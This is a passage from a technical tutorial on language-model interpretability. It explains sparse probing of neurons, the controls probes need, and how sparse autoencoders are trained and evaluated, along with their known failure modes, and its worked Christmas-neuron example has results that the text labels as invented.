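| Search for the best combination, up to a minute | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 53 s |

The simplest method scores almost as well as the slowest, so a beginner can just rank neurons by their difference of means. Eight random neurons already score 0.76 (first row), so a score of 0.8 with eight selected neurons would be weak evidence that those particular neurons represent the concept.

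Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that in multilingual BERT, a strong classifier sometimes did better with a deliberately reversed ranking of neurons than a weaker classifier did with its own best ranking. Rankings are therefore comparable only if the same classifier tests all of them.

### French, Go and "social security"

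Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probes to seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 features in ten groups, including languages, programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. To study how spread out each feature was, they reduced *k*, the number of neurons a probe could use, step by step from 256 to 1.

The clearest single neurons responded to the kind of text as a whole. One was active on nearly all tokens in French passages and on few tokens elsewhere. Another, in layer 6 of the 16-layer Pythia 1B, responded to Go code. It was active on the keyword "return" only in Go, although many programming languages have that keyword.

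When the researchers fixed a French neuron at zero, the model's predictions got worse on French text and hardly changed on other text. Prediction error on French rose by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. Larger models apparently have other ways of handling French. Even these neurons don't match human concepts exactly. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and many code neurons are inactive in comments.

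Compound words gave the opposite result. For each of 21 compounds, the researchers collected 2,000 short texts ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by something else. Many single neurons in early layers separated these sets almost perfectly. But on a much larger collection of text, the same neurons were active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For "social security", no single neuron was reliable, but the summed activations of three neurons in one layer separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination observed.

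Superposition predicts this pattern, in which each of the three neurons responds to many phrases but few phrases activate all three. Two-word phrases suit superposition because a text can end in only one of them at a time, so they never interfere by being present together. The pattern is also the best evidence so far that the toy networks' behavior occurs in real language models, though it comes from a selected example.

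The results also differ by depth. In the first quarter of the layers, neurons tend to have large reading weights and strongly negative constants, which results on toy networks suggest are signs of superposition. Neurons that respond to the kind of text are mostly in the middle layers. This supports looking for a Christmas neuron in the middle of GPT-2 XL, although text about Christmas is much rarer than French text.

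Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but not for every kind of feature. Features for programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons, while those for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some features may even spread across more neurons as a model grows. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and words capitalized for emphasis.

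Some searches failed, including one for a feature that marks false statements. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until *k* reached about 1,024, where it was 90%. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

### Controls

A probe can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with the concept, and no single control rules out all of them.

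A probe should also work on texts from a source it wasn't trained on. One trained on web pages, for example, should work on novels. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate true from false comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. In the two larger models, accuracy was over 95%, so the probes can't have relied on the wording of the comparisons. Probes trained only to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some of the other datasets, so probability is unlikely to explain the truth probes' success.

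**Shuffled labels.** If the labels are random, accuracy on new texts should fall to chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels had average accuracies between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task with two equally common answers, while probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect. If the texts come in pairs, a coin toss can decide which text in each pair gets the Christmas label. Twenty shuffles are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, since the smallest possible *p*-value is then 1/21. But shuffling can't detect a confound. If all the Christmas texts are longer, a probe for length will score well with the real labels and badly with the shuffled ones, just as a Christmas probe would.

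A stricter control shuffles labels only within groups of similar examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from a model's activations at different positions in its reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. Probes with the real labels still scored higher than those with shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In a search for a Christmas feature, one could shuffle labels among passages of similar length.

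**Random labels for words.** Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word a fixed random part of speech and trained a second probe to predict it. Using activations from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, which is a reason to prefer simple probes.

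Comparing layers by the gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify there. Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, since it treats "love" as always a noun or always a verb.

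A **bag-of-words baseline** is a classifier that uses only how often each word occurs in a passage. If it does as well as a probe on layer 20, the texts are too easy and the probe's score isn't evidence of an abstract feature. Gurnee and colleagues compared their probes with random neurons and random directions but not with word counts, which would surely identify French. Their French result is still interesting because a single neuron is enough to identify the language, and removing it worsens the model's predictions specifically on French text.

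Some properties are already in the embedding of the current token. Gurnee and colleagues found no sparse representation of prefixes and suffixes, and suggest that the model doesn't need neurons to represent what the embedding already contains. If a probe on the embeddings is as accurate as one on layer 20, the middle layers have probably only passed the information along. For pairs of texts that end with the same token, a probe on that token's embedding must score exactly 50%, so any other score means the setup has an error.

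A model with random weights is a useful extra comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of an untrained BERT. These activations still contain information about the words in the text, so a probe can learn which words go with positive reviews.

### Chance hits among many neurons

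The salmon in that title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

If none of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons has anything to do with Christmas and a researcher tests each at a threshold of 0.001, about 307 will pass by chance. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for an overall error rate of 5%, each neuron would need a *p*-value below 0.05 / 307,200, or about 0.00000016. It's often simpler to take the best 20 neurons and test them again on new texts. At a threshold of 0.001, the expected number that pass by chance is only 0.02.

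Neither remedy removes confounds. A neuron that responds to trees would pass both tests if the Christmas texts mention trees more often.

### An invented search for a Christmas neuron

All results in this example are invented. A researcher writes 1,000 pairs of web-style passages like the one about the glass star. The researcher uses 600 pairs to search, 200 to choose among candidates and 200 for the final test. Another 200 pairs come from novels.

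The researcher first checks whether the model represents Christmas at all, using a difference-of-means probe on the residual stream. If it does, the researcher ranks all 102,400 neurons in layers 16 to 31 by their difference of means, divided by how much that difference varies from pair to pair. Without this division, neurons with large activations would dominate the list. About 102 neurons would pass a significance threshold of 0.001 by chance, and 2,300 pass it. The researcher tests the top 20 on the second set of pairs and keeps the best, a neuron in layer 21.

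| Classifier (invented results) | Accuracy on web passages | Accuracy on novels |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 71% | 58% |
| Embedding of the last token | 50% | 50% |
| Residual stream after layer 20 | 96% | 91% |
| The same with shuffled labels | 50% | 51% |
| Best single neuron, layer 21 | 94.5% | 83% |

The residual stream contains information that word counts can't explain, and one neuron captures most of it. The drop on novels suggests that the neuron responds partly to something typical of web pages.

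On the web passages, the neuron is active on 180 of the 200 Christmas texts and 2 of the 200 others, so its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate 1%. Its precision on this balanced set is 180 / 182, or 99%. In ordinary text, though, perhaps one token in a thousand is about Christmas. If the same rates hold, a million tokens will contain:

- 1,000 Christmas tokens, of which the neuron is active on 900
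- 999,000 other tokens, of which it is active on 9,990

Precision is now 900 / 10,890, or about 8%. Only the frequency of the concept has changed, not the neuron. To reach 90% precision, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, and 200 texts are far too few to measure a rate that low. With 2 errors in 200 texts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, which puts precision between about 2% and 43%.

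The next step is therefore to run the model on ordinary text and read a sample of the neuron's false positives. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score was above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, so the neuron probably represents headings in general. If most of the Christmas neuron's false positives were about Easter and church services, "Christian holidays" would be a better description. If they had nothing in common, the neuron would be polysemantic.

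### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Antverg and Belinkov set some of the 768 numbers in a layer of multilingual BERT to zero. In most cases, the output stayed the same after they had removed 200 to 300 numbers from a middle or late layer. They also shifted selected numbers to change a word's grammar, for example from "sleeps" to "slept". Shifting the numbers with the largest difference of means usually worked best, even though probes predicted grammar better from numbers chosen in other ways. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found that removing single neurons for facts about people, such as gender or occupation, had very little effect on the model's answers.

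A successful probe also doesn't show that the model has a single feature for the concept. If a model has one direction for red and another for triangles, a probe on their sum can detect red triangles, although the model has no separate feature for them. A sparse probe for athletes might likewise combine a football neuron, a baseball neuron and a basketball neuron. A good score for several neurons together is therefore weak evidence of superposition. Checking which neurons are active on the same texts helps, since in the athlete example each athlete would activate only one of the three.

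Even a single neuron may represent something broader than the label. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to athletes in particular sports. Most of the neurons they found responded to the sport in general, including words that weren't names, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to represent Canada.

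## Learning features without labels: sparse autoencoders

A probe can find a Christmas feature only if someone thinks of Christmas and writes texts about it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a set of directions from a large sample of a model's activations, so that adding up a few directions closely approximates any one activation. A researcher then works out what each direction responds to.

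This can find features that nobody would have thought to test. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a latent in GPT-2 Small that is active when an unexpected token breaks a repeated pattern. The directions also don't have to match single neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a latent for Arabic script in a model with 512 neurons. When they searched each neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic, they found only one passage, for one neuron.

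### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE's encoder turns an activation into a longer list of latent activations, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_e(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*_e)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

- *x* is the original activation, a list of *n* numbers (1,600 for GPT-2 XL's residual stream), and *x̂* is its reconstruction.
- *f* contains the activations of the *m* latents.
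- *W*_e is the encoder matrix. Each of its *m* rows is one latent's reading direction.
- *W*_d is the decoder matrix. Each of its *m* columns is one latent's writing direction, with length 1.
- *b*_e is a list of *m* constants, one per latent, and *b*_d is a list of *n* constants that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end.

A latent therefore has a reading and a writing direction, like a neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) made the two identical, while Bricken and colleagues let them differ. When Nanda replicated the Bricken results on another small model, the two directions had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction). His explanation is that the reading direction has to distinguish the feature from similar ones, while the writing direction only has to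 match the feature itself. The writing direction, usually called the decoder direction, is therefore the better guess at where the model stores the feature.

Training minimises the average over many activations of

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. ‖*f*‖₁ is the sum of the latent activations, and *λ* sets how heavily to penalise it. The decoder columns need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise halve every latent activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without making the activations sparser.

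Suppose an SAE reads and writes along exactly the three directions in the triangle of French, Christmas and code, and all its constants are zero. A French text has the activation (0.87, 0.5), so the latents are (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect. A French text about Christmas has the activation (0, 1), so the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the reconstruction is (0, 0.5), only half as long as it should be. SAEs depend on features being rare for the same reason that superposition does.

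With 25,600 latents and only 1,600 numbers to match, infinitely many combinations of latents give the same activation. Requiring most latents to be zero narrows this down, but finding the best combination is still very hard to compute. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple one-step encoder partly for this reason, and partly because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

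### Keeping most latents at zero

The L1 penalty in the loss above makes active latents too weak. If a single latent has the right direction and the feature's true strength is *a*, the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + *λf*, which is smallest at *f* = *a* − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.4, the SAE outputs 2.8 for a strength of 3 and zero for any strength below 0.2. Gao and colleagues confirmed this shrinkage by readjusting the active latents for the best reconstruction, which raised the activations in L1 SAEs on average.

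Their alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latents for each token. This avoids shrinkage and lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly. But a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one. The SAE also becomes tuned to its *k*, and reconstructions get much worse if someone later allows many more active latents.

JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold *θ*. Values above it stay unchanged and values below it become zero, so the number of active latents can vary. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained such SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents rather than the sum of their activations, which also avoids shrinkage. This number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for adjusting the thresholds. The researchers therefore used an approximate gradient, which requires choosing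 how close to the threshold an input must be to contribute to the gradient.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens. If the batch has *B* tokens, it keeps *Bk* latents in total, and they can be unevenly distributed. In this invented example, the batch has two tokens and four latents:

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, as in the L1 version | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
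| TopK, *k* = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, *θ* = 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |

No version is clearly best. Gao and colleagues found that TopK did best overall on OpenAI's models, even against an earlier threshold method. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU gave better reconstructions than TopK on Gemma 2 9B at the same sparsity. Each group favours its own method, but choosing among the newer versions matters less than avoiding the plain L1 penalty.

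### Training, step by step

1. Gather activations. Run the language model on varied text and record the activations at one layer. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them, so that each batch contained many kinds of text. They also avoided repeating data.
2. Normalise them. Gao and colleagues subtracted the mean of each activation's own entries and scaled the result to length 1. This stops the very large activations at the first token of a text from dominating the error.
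3. Train. Start with random decoder directions, and give each latent the same reading direction as its writing direction. After every update, rescale the decoder columns to length 1.
4. Revive dead latents, which have stopped activating on any text. A latent at zero gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can't recover by itself.
5. Inspect the result. Check how many latents are alive and how often each is active, then read a random sample of them.

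The fourth step matters more as SAEs get larger. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens, and up to 90% of latents died when they took no steps to prevent it. Bricken and colleagues had used resampling, which points dead latents towards activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. In January 2024, Anthropic described a replacement called ghost grads, which left few or no dead latents but roughly doubled the computation. Within months, the researchers added a note saying that their views on it had changed.

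Gao and colleagues' solution requires less computation. It uses a few hundred dead latents to predict the error that remains after the normal reconstruction, and adds a small multiple of the error in that prediction to the loss. This increases computation by about 10%. Combined with initializing each latent's reading and writing directions to match, it left only 7% of latents dead in an SAE with 16 million latents.

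### What it costs for GPT-2 XL

The residual stream at each layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 dimensions, so an SAE with 16 times as many latents as inputs has 25,600 latents. Its encoder and decoder each have 1,600 × 25,600 weights, about 82 million in total, or 5% of GPT-2 XL's parameter count. The same expansion on a layer's 6,400 neurons would need 102,400 latents and 1.3 billion weights, nearly as many as GPT-2 XL itself.

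Computing the activations takes longer than training the SAE. By a common rule of thumb, running a network takes two operations per weight per token, and training it takes six. Running the first 24 layers of GPT-2 XL, which have about 740 million weights, therefore takes about 1.5 billion operations per token, and training the SAE takes another 0.5 billion. We can roughly estimate that a GPU sustaining 50 trillion operations per second would finish both steps for 500 million tokens in about five and a half hours, so someone who can rent a single GPU could do the project.

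Published runs differ enormously in size:

| Source | Activations from | Latents | Amount of training data | Reported hardware or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | residual streams of Pythia-70M and 410M | mostly up to 8 times the width | 5 to 50 million tokens, used one to three times | under an hour on one A40 GPU |
| Bricken and colleagues | neurons of a one-layer model | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion tokens | not given |
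| Gao and colleagues | residual stream of GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion tokens | latents split into 512 parts |
| He and colleagues | three points in Qwen3 models | about 16,000 or 65,000 | drawn from about 9 billion tokens | 14 H20 GPUs, hours not given |

The amount of data limits which features an SAE can find. A feature present on one token in 100,000 appears 300 times in 30 million tokens and 5,000 times in 500 million. For GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as *m*^0.6, where *m* is the number of latents, so doubling *m* takes about 1.5 times as much data. They expect this pattern to stop holding eventually, because each latent would receive less and less training.

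### Measuring the result

Three numbers usually accompany an SAE. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Unexplained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of always predicting the average activation *x̄*:

unexplained variance = Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when it continues from the reconstruction:

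loss recovered = (*L*_zero − *L*_SAE) / (*L*_zero − *L*_model)

Here *L*_model is the model's normal prediction loss, *L*_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and *L*_zero is the loss when those activations are all set to zero.

Better reconstruction usually requires more active latents per token. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for this trade-off to their GPT-4 SAEs. With 131,072 latents in total, it gives an unexplained variance of about 0.42 when 32 are active and 0.34 when 128 are active. Keeping 32 active but increasing the total to 16.8 million gives about 0.30. Using four times as many latents per token therefore achieves about two-thirds of the improvement from having 128 times as many in total. In the formula, about 0.20 of the unexplained variance at 32 active latents doesn't depend on the total, so a larger SAE alone would never remove the error.

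Loss recovered can make a poor SAE look good. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer-2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with its SAE reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the prediction loss, and lower is better.) If zeroing the stream left the model guessing evenly among about 50,000 tokens, this would count as 94% of the loss recovered. A much more informative measure is how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text equally well. Gao and colleagues report 98.2% of the loss recovered for their largest GPT-4 SAE, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

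The measures can also disagree. In He and colleagues' Qwen3 SAEs, raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the unexplained variance but generally improved the model's predictions. None of the measures captures interpretability. An SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly with L0 = 1 by giving each its own latent, but this would provide no insight.

### The founding results

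Bricken and colleagues wanted a model small enough to study thoroughly, so they trained a one-layer transformer. Most of their analysis covers an SAE with 4,096 latents, of which 168 were dead and 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. One of the researchers scored a sample of the other latents and some neurons for interpretability, from 0 to 14, without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, not only the top ones. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

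They also tested whether the explanations predicted the latents' effects on the output. Claude read an explanation based mostly on a latent's inputs and judged which tokens the latent should promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is stronger evidence than the scores for activations, because the SAE isn't trained on the model's output. Claude's scores for activations even had a higher median when the SAE's training data came from a model with shuffled weights, where many latents responded to just one token.

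The SAE recovered 79% of the loss that the MLP layer accounts for, and a version with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. But a one-layer model has no middle layers, and its features affect the output almost directly, so these results don't show that the method would work in layer 20 of GPT-2 XL.

Cunningham and colleagues tested deeper models at about the same time. Using OpenAI's method of explaining and simulating activations, they compared SAE latents with single entries of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by two standard methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions that are as statistically independent as possible. In Pythia-70M, latents from the early layers were much more interpretable than any of the alternatives.

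The advantage shrank with depth, however. By layer 4 (the layers are numbered 0 to 5), SAE latents scored about as well as ICA components, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. This could mean that SAEs work less well there, or that GPT-4 had more trouble explaining features that depend on context or mainly affect the output. Even in layer 1, not every latent had a good explanation. The first five in the list scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

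The method also worked better on the residual stream than on MLP neurons. When an SAE trained on MLP neurons had twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes so many latents were dead that fewer than half were active enough to explain. Later training methods have reduced this problem, but the residual stream is still the easier place to start.

Gao and colleagues then showed that the method could scale from GPT-2 Small to GPT-4. For each of 61 labelled tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, they found the single GPT-2 Small latent that best predicted the label. These latents did substantially better than the best single entries of the residual stream. Removing a latent changed the scores of effectively 10 to 14% of tokens, compared with 60% for removing an entry of the stream.

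Most of the GPT-2 Small latents that OpenAI examined seemed interpretable, even on random examples. Some GPT-4 latents captured more complex concepts, such as algebraic rings, but many also responded to unrelated text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts*, OpenAI thought that capturing everything in GPT-4 might take billions or even trillions of latents. Training at this scale worked and produced many useful latents, but by that estimate the set was far from complete.

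### Training practice in 2026

By 2026, JumpReLU and BatchTopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had mostly replaced the plain L1 version. He et al. used JumpReLU for their Qwen3 SAEs and increased the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 2,000 steps. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold after training, because otherwise a token's active latents would depend on the other texts in the batch. The finished SAE is then a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents instead of one for each. For a first SAE on GPT-2 XL, BatchTopK is probably simpler, since *k* directly sets the average number of active latents and training needs no approximate gradient for the thresholds.

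Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) argue in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* that the main difficulty is now finding the interesting latents among hundreds of thousands or millions, rather than training the autoencoder. Their example uses 36,864 latents from one layer of the small model SmolLM2. GPT-5 mini explained each latent from its 16 top-activating passages, and a program placed latents with similar explanations near each other on a map. Such a map can suggest where to look, but any mistakes in the explanations carry over to it.

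### Reading one latent

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5, so "Arabic script" describes the latent well only when it is strongly active.

The researcher should also look for Arabic text on which the latent is inactive. It is often inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another latent is active in exactly those places, so the SAE still represents the text as Arabic.

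The next check is which tokens the decoder direction *d* promotes. For an SAE on the residual stream, the calculation is the same as for a neuron's writing direction. An SAE on MLP neurons requires first multiplying *d* by the neurons' writing directions. For the Arabic latent, the top tokens are mostly Arabic characters and pieces of them, which agrees with its inputs. In layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens may be much less clear, as they are for neurons at that depth.

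The last check is to compare the latent with its nearest neighbours, the latents whose decoder directions have the highest dot products with *d*. All columns have length 1, so these dot products are cosine similarities. The comparison often shows that a description is too broad. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active mainly on apostrophes, with lower activations on other punctuation. Removing it mostly lowered the score of "s" as the next token. Two other latents also responded to apostrophes, but in phrases like "we'll" and "don't". "Apostrophes" would fit the top examples of all three, so "apostrophes likely to be followed by 's'" is a better description of the first.

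## How sparse autoencoders mislead, and what they are compared with

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent may not match a feature of the model, even when its top-activating examples share a clear pattern. SAEs are trained only to reconstruct activations accurately from a few active latents, and they can do this without learning a separate latent for each of the model's features. Users can check for signs of each known failure. On several practical tasks, SAEs have also done worse than much simpler methods.

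### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often replaces one general latent with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. If the language model uses the general category, no single latent in the larger SAE represents it.

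In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. One layer-0 SAE had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a sparse probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted an added latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. Splitting does little harm as long as the user finds all the parts.

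Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "holiday" along a direction *p* and "Christmas" along a direction *c* at right angles to it, and every Christmas text has both features at strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each feature would activate both on these texts, for a total activation of 2. It could instead give the Christmas latent the direction (*p* + *c*)/√2 and leave the holiday latent off. The reconstruction is still perfect, but it now takes one active latent instead of two, with an activation of √2 (about 1.41), so the L1 penalty falls by 29%. The holiday latent does not activate on Christmas texts, but its top-activating examples still look right because it responds to Easter and Thanksgiving.

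Chanin and colleagues produced this effect with four invented features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only with another, the general latent developed this gap.

They found the same thing in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6,510 activates on words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but does not activate on "short". Latent 1,085 activates on "short" and its variants. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of latent 6,510's, but it is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream. Removing latent 1,085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers took the S direction out of the latent, removing the rest made no significant difference.

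Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. It was measured as the share of words for which a probe identifies the letter, all the main latents for that letter are inactive, and one other latent clearly supplies the information. This measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several other latents supply the information together or where the main latent is active but weaker than it should be. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of 26, because attention has by then copied the letter to a later token.

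*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, includes a version of the absorption metric that covers partial and shared absorption. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), this version gives more consistent results across layers because it measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction instead of removing latents.

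Absorption shows up as low recall with no obvious pattern in the misses. Top-activating examples can't reveal it, so a user has to collect texts that should activate the latent and check which other latents are active on the texts where the latent doesn't fire.

Training for sparsity can also merge features. If two properties often occur together, an SAE can activate fewer latents by representing the combination with one latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first, split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

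### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE starts training from random directions set by a number called the seed. If SAEs recovered a fixed list of features, the seed wouldn't matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training two SAEs from different seeds on the same MLP of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents. They matched each latent with one in the other SAE and counted the pair as shared only if the two reading directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two writing directions did too.

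SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. Larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

The latents unique to one seed had lower explanation scores on average, but some scored well. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. So a single SAE probably misses some interpretable latents that would appear with another seed.

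*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies that found high agreement between seeds on GPT-2 used L1 SAEs with fewer latents. In their own tests, L1 SAEs also agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, and looked in each for a latent with a similar decoder direction, again with a threshold of 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares types of SAE with 16,384 latents:

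| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, which also required the reading directions to match. They still qualify the usual advice against L1 SAEs, which reconstruct worse but are much more repeatable. JumpReLU looks like a good compromise for someone who wants to report individual latents.

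More training helped, but about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely they are active. Unstable latents also tend to respond to fragments of words. The term "substring" appears in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

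Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds often represent the same information in different ways. The unstable latents of one SAE span roughly the same region of the activation space as those of another, but the individual directions differ. Many different sets of directions can describe points on a plane equally well, and the seed may determine which set an SAE learns. In a test with invented features, those confined to a shared plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others nearly always did. This doesn't prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 has the same cause.

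### Convincing latents from random models

An SAE can produce latents with good explanations even if the language model has never been trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in new passages activated the latent.

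Trained and random versions of the larger models often had similar scores. The difference was clearer in the smallest model. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

That control suggests that the SAEs were picking up individual words, which even an untrained model's activations reflect. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, one layer-12 latent is active on the word "trainers", whether it means shoes or people.

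Heap and colleagues measure how many different tokens activate a latent by the entropy of its total activation across tokens, which is 0 if a single token accounts for all of it. This entropy rose with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers have more abstract features, but stayed low in random models. A layer-20 latent that responds to a single token is therefore poor evidence of anything the middle layers have computed.

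Heap and colleagues argue that average explanation scores can't show whether SAEs learn anything from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds is more informative. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although explanation scores could still be high.

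### What the reconstruction leaves out

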